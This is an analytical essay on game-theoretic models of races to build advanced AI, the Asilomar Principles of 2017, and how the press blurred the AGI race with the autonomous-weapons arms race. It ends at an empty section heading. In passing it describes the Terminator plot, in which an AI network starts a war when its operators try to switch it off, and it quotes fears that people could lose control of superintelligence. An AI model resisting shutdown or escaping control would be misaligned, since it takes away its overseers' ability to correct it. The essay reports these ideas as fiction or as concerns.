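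Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall risk by averaging the winner's chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have. The results are below, with k as defined above.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
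| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

These formulas give the following risks for some sample races.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | µ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
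| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

In the first row, two ignorant teams take every precaution even though each regards the other's success as at least as bad as a disaster. So in the model, racing does not always lead teams to cut precautions. But with three more teams, a disaster becomes more likely than not.

Halving enmity, from the third row to the fourth, removes the risk if the teams are ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues write, "Friendly teams make friendly AIs". But if teams know only their own capability, their formula for two teams and µ = 1 shows the risk falling only to 33 per cent as enmity approaches zero. A strong team that hardly cares who wins still has a reason to cut its precautions, because otherwise it may lose to a weaker team that has taken fewer.

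### How knowledge can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Ignorance is always the safest of the three situations, or equal safest, because a team that knows nothing has to act as though it were average. Once teams know their own capabilities, weak teams know they need to gamble, and stronger teams cut safety to avoid losing to them. If teams can also see their rivals' capabilities, a leader with a small margin knows exactly how small its lead is.

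The difference is largest when skill matters a lot, as in the last row of the table. If teams know only their own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak. Since the winner is the strongest team, all the teams must then be weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. If everyone's capability is known, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, however strong both are, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. With two teams and µ = 10, the risk is 1 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 10 per cent if everyone's is known.

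But seeing one's rivals can also leave the risk unchanged or reduce it. At maximum enmity it makes no difference as long as µ is 1 or less, which is why two of the figures in the third row are the same. At lower enmity it can reduce the risk, as in the fourth row, where the risk falls from 56 per cent to 42 per cent when the teams can see each other as well as themselves. The second team doesn't much mind losing, so it will not take large risks to win, and a leader that can see a lead of 0.5 can choose total safety without losing the race. A leader that cannot see its lead has to give up some safety in case a rival is close behind.

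With private knowledge, adding teams can also lower the risk instead of raising it. When e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams but only 1.3 per cent for five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

This makes it hard to turn the result into advice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share information when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, and keep it secret when either is higher. But they admit that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. Nobody has measured enmity or the importance of skill for real AI projects.

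### Doubts about the assumptions

The percentages cannot serve as forecasts because nobody has measured µ. For two ignorant teams at maximum enmity, changing µ from 1 to 2 reduces the risk from 50 per cent to zero. The model can show whether a change raises or lowers the risk only if its assumptions are roughly right, and several are doubtful.

In the model, a team can always make its AI completely safe by giving up one point. In reality, a team might take every precaution it can think of and still build something dangerous. The teams in the model also agree on how dangerous each level of precaution is. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out in 2011 that real teams might not, and that the powers with the most optimistic or careless view of the risk would then be more likely to take the lead. The 2013 model leaves out such disagreement, which would probably make the race more dangerous.

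In the model, safety is also purely a handicap in the race. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage objected in *Superintelligence 28* that the model was probably "too simple" to fit reality well. He suggested that customers might reward careful companies, and that AI designed to work closely with people might need safety to be useful at all. If so, the best companies might invest heavily in safety out of self-interest. Another participant replied that theorists should concentrate on cases where incentives don't already favour safety, because there is little to fix where they do. That is a good reason to study the dangerous cases, but it doesn't show that they are the likely ones.

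The race is assumed to end when one team wins, so only the winner's safety matters. This is reasonable if the first AI brings a decisive strategic advantage, because the winner could stop everyone else. If it does not, the second and third teams will finish too, and the world's safety will depend on their precautions as well as the winner's. The prize for winning would also be smaller, which should make all the teams more careful.

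In the journal version of the paper, Armstrong and colleagues added the caveat that their findings would be useful if they held in more realistic models. Other researchers have since built such models.

### Races that take time

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives the race many rounds, with a small reward in each and a large prize at the end. Teams that ignore safety move faster, but they risk losing everything they have gained in a setback. Other teams can copy whichever behaviour brings the largest reward.

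The results depend on how long the race is. In a short race the final prize matters most, and there are three zones, set by the chance of a setback. Suppose that ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of a setback is above 78 per cent, teams choose safety without any pressure. If it is below 33 per cent, teams are better off on average when everyone ignores safety. Between these figures, every team would do better if all developed AI safely, but an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads. Regulation helps only in this middle zone. With more than two teams, the middle zone grows and the zone in which teams choose safety without pressure disappears. In a long race the small rewards matter more than the final prize, and safe teams usually do better.

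Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking. But they measure welfare by the average benefit to the racers, and most victims of a disaster caused by general AI would not be in the race. Their argument for risk-taking suits a race to dominate an ordinary market much better. They also cite the many letters from scientists opposing military uses of AI as a reason to worry about the race, although their model, like the one from 2013, has nothing to do with weapons.

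Time makes the greatest difference to the finding about information. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that keep improving their technology until they decide to stop for good. Meanwhile, the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits rises or stays constant. Once the risk is high enough, each company prefers to stop if the other does. If they can observe each other perfectly, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

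Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite, because the information is of a different kind. A team that knows how strong a rival is can judge how much risk it needs to take, while seeing that a rival has stopped gives it a reason to stop too. In the 2013 model, nobody can respond to a rival's restraint because everyone chooses only once. Real companies can, so the older result seems a weak argument for secrecy.

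Fudenberg and Koh do not think transparency always helps, though. Each company would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped. If the companies trust each other's rationality only moderately, somewhat faster detection can make waiting more attractive and destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once. Detection must become faster still to restore that equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models two companies that can pause and restart AI development while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, even though both companies care only about their own profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome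 can be stable. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that builds systems in secret can gain a large lead before its rival responds. This matters because AI companies' internal systems are often ahead of the ones they release.

### Is losing worse than disaster?

Two recent models give opposite predictions about what states would do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to AGI as a contest to move first. A catastrophe would hit both states whichever moved first, so each disregards that risk when deciding whether to go first and acts on its fear of coming second. The model predicts a race to the bottom on safety.

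Roussel and colleagues disagree. In their model, two states can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, or pause and take the greatest possible care. Each state pauses out of self-interest if a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the advantage of winning. Otherwise they race, especially when they are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues say these two outcomes agree with the findings of Armstrong and colleagues, and they add two more. In one, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each is afraid of pausing alone. This is the more hopeful of the two, because diplomacy could solve it. In the other, the leader pauses for fear of disaster, while the weaker state races on because it sees a chance to overtake.

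Two of the co-authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. This connection is a reason to examine the assumptions closely, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong. The co-authors present the idea that a catastrophe can be far worse than losing the race as an advance. The 2013 model can already represent much of this, since only the proportions matter. If a disaster would be ten times as bad for a team as losing, with both measured against winning, then the team's enmity is 0.1. The new outcomes may be due more to the all-or-nothing choice between racing and pausing.

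The two models differ over whether one state's restraint makes it much safer. If its rival will cause the disaster anyway, pausing will not prevent it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write that supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, and that people may overestimate what the winner would gain.

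### More competitors and more speed

The finding that extra competitors add danger has held up better than the one about information. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models companies that choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys the prospects of all of them, so the risk no longer depends only on the winner. Each company counts only its own share of that loss, and in the main version of the model, adding companies makes each one race harder. If each extra company instead adds a fixed danger of its own, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

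Gan assumes that three racing companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan calculates that a common limit on research, chosen to suit the companies' joint interests, would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. The reliability of these results depends on that of the scenario. Gan also finds that the contest for first place explains most of the companies' speed, but he set their sensitivity to the contest so that they would race at the assumed speed.

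Gan's treatment of openness helps clear up the earlier puzzle about information. Knowing that a rival is strong may push a company to take risks, but if every company published its technical discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the common pace. Gan admits that real publication is late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read it too.

In Gan's main calculation, the companies always devote 5 per cent of their computing power to safety work. The danger comes from moving too fast for safety research to keep up. If they kept racing, raising the safety share to 25 per cent at every company would reduce the risk only from 75 to about 54 per cent.

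## Did the Asilomar Principles of 2017 keep the two races apart?

The 23 Asilomar Principles deal with the two races in separate sentences, so anyone who reads the full text can tell them apart. The titles are less clear, because the principle about autonomous weapons is titled "AI Arms Race", which on its own could mean either race.

The principles came out of a conference attended by people from both debates. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) names the people in the group photograph. They include Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who had modelled the race between AI teams, as well as Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Toby Walsh, who wanted to stop autonomous weapons.

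Even at the Asilomar conference, people did not agree on what to call the races. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), the Slate Star Codex blogger Scott Alexander recalls that many of the political scientists and lawyers "focused on autonomous weapons, but some were thinking about AI arms races". By AI arms races he meant teams competing to build superintelligence and skipping safety tests. A week earlier, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had published the Asilomar Principles, which use the same phrase for the weapons race.

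### The wording of the three principles

According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the Future of Life Institute drafted a list of principles by condensing the views in existing reports on AI, then revised it after surveying the people who were coming to the conference. There, small groups discussed the wording and sometimes produced several rival versions of one principle. A last survey measured support for each version, and at least 90 per cent of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list. Wording usually has to be mild to win that much support. Alexander thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes", although he heard that people at some tables nearly came to blows over them.

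In Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), the three principles that matter here stand under three different headings.

| Principle | Heading | Whom it addresses | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, Race Avoidance | Research Issues | "Teams developing AI systems" | They should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" |
| 18, AI Arms Race | Ethics and Values | Nobody in particular | "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" |
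| 23, Common Good | Longer-term Issues | Nobody in particular | Superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization" |

Only the title of principle 5 mentions a race. The principle also covers much more than AGI, since a team that rushed out an unsafe self-driving car would violate it just as a team rushing towards AGI would. It is listed with the principles on research funding and research culture, well away from those on superintelligence.

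Principle 23 is close to the "common good principle" that Bostrom had proposed in *Superintelligence*. In terms of the 2013 race model, teams that followed principle 5 would choose a higher level of safety. Principle 23 would lower enmity, because a team that expects its rival's AI to benefit everyone loses little by coming second. It would not make principle 5 unnecessary, because in the model some risk can remain even when enmity is close to zero.

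Principle 18 is only about weapons, but it is much weaker than the open letter of July 2015. The letter's signatories wanted a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, while the principle does not call for a ban or mention human control. A state could keep autonomous weapons and still comply if no rival was building any, because it would not be in an arms race. The principle also does not mention the terrorists and warlords who, according to the letter, would end up with the weapons.

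Principle 16, "Human Control", would allow a commander to let a drone pick its own targets, because it leaves people to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". In Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview* (2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene found it unclear how anyone could violate this principle, since people build AI systems and so in some sense delegate every decision those systems make.

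### Whose fault is a race?

Dan Weld signed the principles but said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he was "a little bit torn". Principle 18 bothered him because it had no "operational form", meaning nobody could tell from it what to do. He asked what force the principle had, since each side in a race can blame the other.

Weld's objection seems right, and the wording of the principle adds to the problem because it does not specify who should act. A ban would partly meet the objection. One can ask whether a particular army has a prohibited weapon without first settling who started the race, even if the answer is hard to check when autonomy depends on software.

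Principle 5 does better on this test, since it gives teams something to do. But each team can make a similar excuse, that its own precautions are adequate and only its rivals are cutting corners. The AI professor Susan Craw doubted that anyone could police the principle "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle", as she told Conn (2017) in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*.

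Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, expected less of principle 18 than Weld did. He told Conn that its main value was in getting societies and countries to discuss the matter, as they had once discussed atomic and biological weapons. He also said that whether states can avoid a race is a "much harder question" than whether they should. Governments already had a forum for discussing autonomous weapons, because CCW members had agreed in December 2016 to start formal talks. The principles do not propose anything similar for AGI.

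Weld also worried that talk of superhuman general AI distracted people from job losses and other more immediate problems. He feared a terrorist programming an AI system to kill all Americans far more than an AI system deciding to do so by itself. So signing the list is poor evidence that someone feared both races.

### FLI's two explanations

In 2017 FLI published a series of articles by Ariel Conn about the principles, including one on each kind of race. The first, *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, appeared on 9 March. Conn clearly separates the two races in a footnote to principle 18, explaining that this principle "specifically addresses lethal autonomous weapons" and that a later article will cover the risks of companies racing to create AI.

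The opening paragraph gives a different impression from the footnote at the bottom of the page. Conn recalls the nuclear arms race, then says in a single sentence that "the race to create increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" is accelerating and that governments are testing AI in weapons. She writes that the two together make many experts worry that a terrifying "AI arms race" has begun. Her evidence is military. The Pentagon had asked for $12–15 billion for AI and autonomous weaponry in its 2017 budget. But she then writes that countries with "lower safety standards" could quickly pull ahead, which is the usual argument about the race to AGI, applied here to weapons.

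Further down, Conn quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who called weaponised AI a weapon of mass destruction and thought an AI arms race was likely to lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The signatories of the 2015 letter had predicted assassinations, oppression and ethnic killing, but not the end of humanity. Yampolskiy did not explain how an arms race would lead to that, and the remark is his whole answer on principle 18 in *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (Conn, 2017). Later in the interview he predicts that people will "lose all control" over superintelligent systems, so he may have imagined a weapons race that ends in superintelligence, or he may have meant that swarms of weapons could kill everyone. Readers of the March article could not tell which he meant, and a few paragraphs earlier they had read Walsh's remark that armies would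 begin with "stupid AI", which describes a very different danger.

Conn's second article, from 4 August, covers principle 5 and treats the race as commercial. The first team to make a breakthrough wins money, prestige and market power, so teams have a reason to skip checks. She quotes Elon Musk, who said that companies "kind of have to race" because if you don't build AI, a competitor that does "will crush you". Greene is harsher on the racers in the same article, calling cutting corners on safety "an act of selfishness", which makes sense only if you expect most of the benefits to go to you.

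The 2013 model is a counterexample to Greene's claim, since even a team that hardly cares who wins may cut its precautions for fear of losing to a more reckless one. People who race for that reason may sincerely believe they are protecting everyone. Principle 5 is more useful against such a race than an appeal to unselfishness, because careful teams have less to fear from the others if they all cooperate on safety.

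The August article also doesn't fully separate the two races. When asked about principle 5, the philosopher Patrick Lin answered that "competition is good, and an arms race is bad". He was using the title of principle 18 for the subject of principle 5. Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017) shows that he chose these words himself.

In the August article, Susan Schneider, another philosopher, worries about "countries or corporations that have a stake in secrecy" and, after an ellipsis, warns that if superintelligent AI is "the result of this race", it could threaten humanity's existence. Because the article is about companies, "this race" reads as a commercial one. *Susan Schneider Interview* (Conn, 2017) includes the omitted sentence, in which Schneider returned to warfare and worried that "we are entering an AI arms race". She was describing a military race that might produce superintelligence.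 When Conn then asked about companies, Schneider called them "a major concern as well" and said that regulators should check AI products before they reach the market, as the American drug regulator checks medicines.

### Did any principle cover states racing to AGI?

Neither principle 5 nor principle 18 covers the race Schneider described. She told Conn that she was also worried about governments using superintelligent AI strategically in war "even if they aren't technically 'autonomous weapons'". A system that plans campaigns or breaks codes does not select targets, so principle 18 would not apply to it. Shulman and Armstrong had outlined the same race between governments in 2011, with their "AI Manhattan Project".

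Principle 5 would partly cover such a project, because a national laboratory is a team developing AI. Its scientists could share safety methods with foreign colleagues if their government let them. But the principle is not addressed to the ministers or generals who can forbid that or set a deadline the scientists cannot safely meet.

Only principle 23 mentions a state, and it covers the purpose of superintelligence and who should benefit from it, not how fast anyone builds it. Two governments could each announce that their superintelligence would serve all humanity, distrust the other's announcement, and race. Each might even cite the principle as its reason for having to win. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for self-improving AI, whether or not a state builds it, but it does not mention cooperation between governments either. The list therefore contains parts of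 an answer to a race between states to build superintelligence, but no principle directly addresses such a race.

The participants were aware of the problem. In Alexander's account on Slate Star Codex, the danger of a race to superintelligence suggests regulation within a country and cooperation between countries. Most of the people at Asilomar were Americans and Europeans, some with good connections to their governments, and they realised that they lacked similar contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. Alexander asked any Chinese or Russian AI scientists among his readers to get in touch. Conn raised the same difficulty at the end of her August article, but described it as Chinese companies trying to catch up with Western ones.

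Greene made the best case for principle 23 as written. In his interview with Conn, he compared the situation to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which defines a fair arrangement as one you would choose without knowing who you were going to be. In 2017 nobody knew which company or nation would get the most powerful AI first, so people could still agree that it should belong to everyone. Greene wanted the norm in place before anyone had it, because once somebody did, he said, "they might feel differently about that".

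This is a good argument for agreeing early, but it requires the likely winners to be among those who agree. Demis Hassabis and Musk endorsed the principles, but they do not commit any government. It is also unclear what the "widely shared ethical ideals" are. Lin expected everyone to say that their own ethics were the best. Schneider thought people could agree only on ideals with little content, such as not harming humans, and even that has exceptions in war.

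The Future of Life Institute did less to explain principle 23 than principles 5 and 18. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists an article about each of the other two, but none devoted to principle 23.

### Hibbard's other arms races

Bill Hibbard, who writes about the safety and ethics of AI, thought the list left out other races as well. He had attended FLI's Puerto Rico conference in 2015 but was not invited to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he approved of principle 18 and noted that he had signed the 2015 letter. But he argued that people also use AI to compete in economics and politics, and that AI arms races there would have results most people would not want.

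In Hibbard's economic arms race, the owners of large AI systems become enormously rich while those who lose their jobs live on subsistence payments. He warned that if the rich can then buy brain enhancements, humanity may in effect split into several species. In his political arms race, parties and advertisers compete to shape opinion. He pointed to the use of data in the American presidential campaigns of 2008, 2012 and 2016, and imagined people growing up with talking AI companions that push them to conform.

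Neither example is the race to AGI that the risk theorists described. They feared that builders in a hurry would lose control of an AI, whereas Hibbard's AI systems may work exactly as their owners want. Principle 5 would not help, since nobody in these examples has to break a safety standard. Principles 14 and 15, on sharing AI's benefits and prosperity, are more relevant, but Hibbard feared that rich owners could satisfy them with those same subsistence payments.

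Hibbard is right that principle 18 covers only one kind of competition. But it was better to have separate principles for separate races, because a principle that covered every kind of "AI arms race" would have been much vaguer, and Weld's question about its force would have been harder to answer. Hibbard mainly wanted a principle that would make the purpose and methods of all advanced AI systems public, and he refused to sign because the list had none.

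### How others summarised the list

The day after FLI published the principles, *Newsweek* ran *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race* (Cuthbertson, 2017). Both men had endorsed the 23 principles, and the headline turned the title of one principle into a personal warning. Cuthbertson begins with principles "to protect mankind from machines and a potential AI arms race", but never explains that the arms race in question is in lethal autonomous weapons. He mentions such weapons only as the subject of an earlier open letter.

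The next part of the article adds to the confusion. Cuthbertson quotes the Stanford computer scientist Stefano Ermon, who was "not a fan of wars" and feared harmful uses of AI. FLI had published this remark as a comment on principle 18, but *Newsweek* did not say so. In the next paragraph, Cuthbertson turns to Musk's worries about Google and Bostrom's view that Google was leading "the global race to create human-level AI". Someone reading quickly would conclude that Google was ahead in the arms race that Musk and Hawking had warned of.

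GeekWire, a technology news site, kept the two issues apart in a single sentence, reporting the need to avoid "an arms race in AI-enabled weapons" and, separately, the need for safety standards. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute, also kept principle 18 apart from superintelligence and described it as being about "the technology already at our disposal".

Some specialists were no more careful than journalists to separate the two races. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers work on keeping very capable AI safe, had staff at Asilomar. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes the principles as cautions "regarding arms races, value misalignment, recursive self-improvement, and superintelligent AI". The summary doesn't mention weapons, and listed with the other three items, "arms races" looks like one more risk from superintelligence. Years later, the AI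 Ethics Lab at Rutgers University introduced the principles by referring to global standards that would prevent "detrimental competition such as an AI arms race", which could describe either race.

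## How did the press and politicians come to speak of one AI arms race?

American news articles about AI were more likely to describe it as a competition, and to mention killer robots, in 2015 than in any other year from 2012 to 2020. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found this by searching millions of articles. Their counts reflect fairly well how much the press wrote about rivalry and about weapons, but they are a poor measure of how often it confused the two races, because the search terms also mix them. The confusion is easier to see in individual speeches, pictures and headlines, including some by people who knew the difference.

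### Counting the frames

A frame is a recurring way of presenting a subject that suggests what the problem is and who should act. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) compared four frames in reporting on AI. The competition frame presents AI development as a race between rivals, such as governments or companies. The killer robots frame is about lethal autonomous weapons. The other two present AI as destroying jobs ("World Without Work") and as creating enormous wealth ("Economic Gold Rush").

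The researchers searched 7.9 million English-language articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then searched these for words and phrases typical of each frame. Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6 per cent, used any of the four frames. The peak year in the table is when a frame appeared in the largest share of AI articles.

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Peak year |
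|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

In 2015 the killer robots frame was almost as common as the competition frame. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four, while competition appeared about as often as the other three combined. Talk of competition continued after its 2015 peak. More than two-fifths of all uses of that frame date from 2020, when there was much more news about AI.

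Imbrie and colleagues note that the peak for killer robots coincided with intensive media outreach by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The open letter of July 2015 seems at least as likely a cause, but yearly figures are too coarse to separate their effects.

These figures also include a lot of advertising. PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases, supplied about 43 per cent of the AI articles and 30 per cent of the uses of the competition frame. If companies issued many more press releases about AI after 2015, the share of articles using the other frames could have fallen without any journalist writing differently. The killer robots frame came much more from reporters, and *The New York Times* alone supplied a quarter of its uses.

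The search also missed many articles. The researchers checked 250 articles and found "only six" that used a frame their search had overlooked. Few articles use a frame at all, so even at that rate the search would have missed about 2,900 articles overall, nearly as many as it found, though a sample of 250 makes this a rough estimate. The database also lacked several important sources, including *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*.

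CSET had tried a similar method on a smaller scale in 2020. *Mainframes* covered only the competition frame, in more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs*. This frame again peaked in 2015 as a share of AI articles. Most people used it to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to argue for a change or to criticise the frame itself. In the United States, the people most often linked with arguments for change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

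In 2020 the researchers took the falling share as a sign that reporting had become more varied and sophisticated. But a year later, after studying a wider range of outlets, they suggested that news for general audiences was converging on the theme of competition. A count of phrases does not fully support either conclusion.

### What the search terms mixed together

An article counted as using the killer robots frame if it mentioned AI along with any term on a list. Most of these terms concern weapons, such as "autonomous weapons", "laws of war" and the name of the CCW. But the list also includes "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", which people who worry about superintelligence often use. An article about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that used either phrase would count as a killer robots article even if it never mentioned a weapon. An article with the word "ban" close to "AI" would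 also count, whatever the ban covered.

Nobody knows how many such articles there were, but they could matter most in 2015, when FLI's January letter and Musk's donation gave reporters good reason to write about existential risk. Part of that year's peak in mentions of killer robots may therefore reflect worry about AGI.

The competition frame mixes the two races in another way. Imbrie and colleagues looked for AI within 20 characters of terms such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage". They meant to include both military and commercial rivalry, and both governments and companies. Google competing with Facebook for programmers therefore counts the same as the United States competing with China in drones. They suggest that future research could separate competition between states from companies' competition for talent. That would help, but it would not isolate the AGI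 race, because both states and companies can take part in it.

Coverage of the July 2015 letter probably fell into both frames. Its signatories wrote of autonomous weapons and of a "military AI arms race", so an article that used both phrases would count under each frame. This may be one reason why both frames peaked in the same year. The number of articles that used both frames would best show how far they merged, but the researchers give an overlap figure only for competition and the gold rush, which shared 40 articles.

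Like Georgetown's researchers, Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021) put all competition together. Their paper, *RheFrameDetect*, describes software that finds talk of AI as a competition between governments or companies. Their examples include "robotic arms race", "AI rivalry" and "5G race". Grouping these may be enough to track whether attitudes were becoming more competitive, which was the purpose, but it doesn't show which danger people feared.

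Articles using the killer robots frame mentioned Musk more than any other person and Google more than any other organisation. Google was also the most-mentioned organisation in articles using the competition frame, and Donald Trump the most-mentioned person. Of the organisations named in killer robots articles, 32 per cent were AI companies, 25 per cent were US government bodies, and about 5 per cent were non-governmental organisations, which had started the campaign against autonomous weapons.

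The researchers do not explain Google's place at the top, but they cite a 2019 article about a former Google employee who feared that killer robots could cause mass atrocities. Google also owned DeepMind, whose head had signed the letters. People who read about autonomous weapons repeatedly saw mentions of a company that was trying to build AGI and an entrepreneur who had helped found another.

### Famous signatories and film robots

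When Musk and Hawking signed the July letter, they were already famous for warning that AI itself, rather than drones, could threaten humanity. In October 2014 Musk had told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In December Hawking had told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

Thousands of AI researchers also signed the letter, but few newspaper readers would have recognised their names. Huddleston's headline in *Fortune* named Musk, which made sense for a business magazine. Even if every sentence of the report was accurate, a reader who remembered Musk's earlier warning could easily take the new one as a continuation of it, especially since the words "AI arms race" and "human control" fit both.

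The *Terminator* films had already combined the two dangers in one story, in which a weapons race produces a superhuman machine that then uses the weapons. An American military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off, and builds robots to hunt down the survivors. The fifth film opened in American cinemas on 1 July 2015, less than four weeks before the letter appeared.

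Articles about autonomous weapons did refer to these films. Imbrie and colleagues found the word "terminator" in 71 articles that used the killer robots frame, or about one in seven of the frame's 480 uses if each article counts as one use. They left the word out of their search terms because it brought in too many unrelated articles. They also thought reporters had increasingly turned to other ways of presenting AI, despite the films' influence on the popular imagination.

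Pictures, like words, could confuse the two subjects. FLI complained on its introductory page about AI risk that typical articles on the subject came with a picture of an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. Such a picture in a story about superintelligence suggests that the danger is an armed machine that hates people. In a story about autonomous weapons, it suggests that armies are about to deploy a machine with a mind of its own. Walsh was worried about weapons too stupid to tell soldiers from civilians, but a picture of Skynet's robots leads readers to imagine highly intelligent ones.

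Hawking's speeches distinguished the two dangers but still encouraged people to merge them. When he opened a new AI research centre in Cambridge in October 2016, he listed powerful autonomous weapons among the dangers of AI, along with new ways for a few people to oppress the many and disruption to the economy. He then said that AI might in future develop a will of its own that conflicted with ours. The 2014 newspaper article had followed the same order, with human misuse first and loss of control later. But he ended the Cambridge speech by saying that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, which applied to the whole list and was the obvious part to quote. He gave a similar list in Lisbon in November 2017.

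Military officers also spoke of losing control. In July 2017 General Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking American officer, argued for keeping the ethical rules of war so that the armed forces would not "unleash on humanity" robots that they "don't know how to control". CNN's headline was "US general warns of out-of-control killer robots", and Imbrie and colleagues use the article as their example of the killer robots frame. Selva was talking about the rules of war, but his wording would fit just as well in a talk about superintelligence.

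### Two introductions by FLI

FLI's *Benefits & Risks* page, written for people new to the subject, describes two ways AI could become dangerous. In the first, people program an AI to do something devastating, as with autonomous weapons. In the second, people program it to do something beneficial, but it finds a destructive way of doing so. This distinction is close to the one between misuse and loss of control.

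The arrangement of the page makes the distinction less clear. The passage first says that a superintelligent AI is unlikely to feel love or hate, then introduces the two scenarios as ways in which "AI" might become a risk, so autonomous weapons come directly after a sentence about superintelligence. Under the weapons scenario, the page warns that an "AI arms race" could lead to an "AI war" with mass casualties. Someone who reads only this part has to work out that the armies might be using quite simple software. The page says only at the end of the paragraph that the risk exists even with narrow AI.

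FLI also had a good reason to discuss the two together. It wanted to explain what could go wrong with AI in general, just as a page on electrical safety would cover both shocks and fires. The problem is the phrase "AI arms race", which sounds as though it refers to the whole subject of the page.

*Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell and FLI released in November 2017, was much harder to misread. It begins with an executive on stage presenting a palm-sized drone. The drone recognises a face, flies at its target and fires a small explosive charge into the head. News reports then show swarms of these drones killing politicians and students, and nobody can establish who sent them. At the end, Russell appears as himself and explains that the film combines existing technologies.

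The drones in the film are frightening because they do exactly what their owners want. The film dramatises the letter's warning that weapons would spread to anyone with money, and hardly touches on its warning about rivalry between major powers. By showing a cheap, toy-sized object instead of a metal skeleton, Russell gave journalists a picture of the weapons danger that had nothing to do with Skynet.

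The film premiered at an event alongside the CCW talks in Geneva and went viral. Imbrie and colleagues think it could explain a small rise in the use of the killer robots frame in 2017. The rise was temporary, even though the film's account of autonomous weapons was clear and popular. By then many politicians and journalists were more interested in which country was ahead in AI.

### Putin, Musk and a third world war

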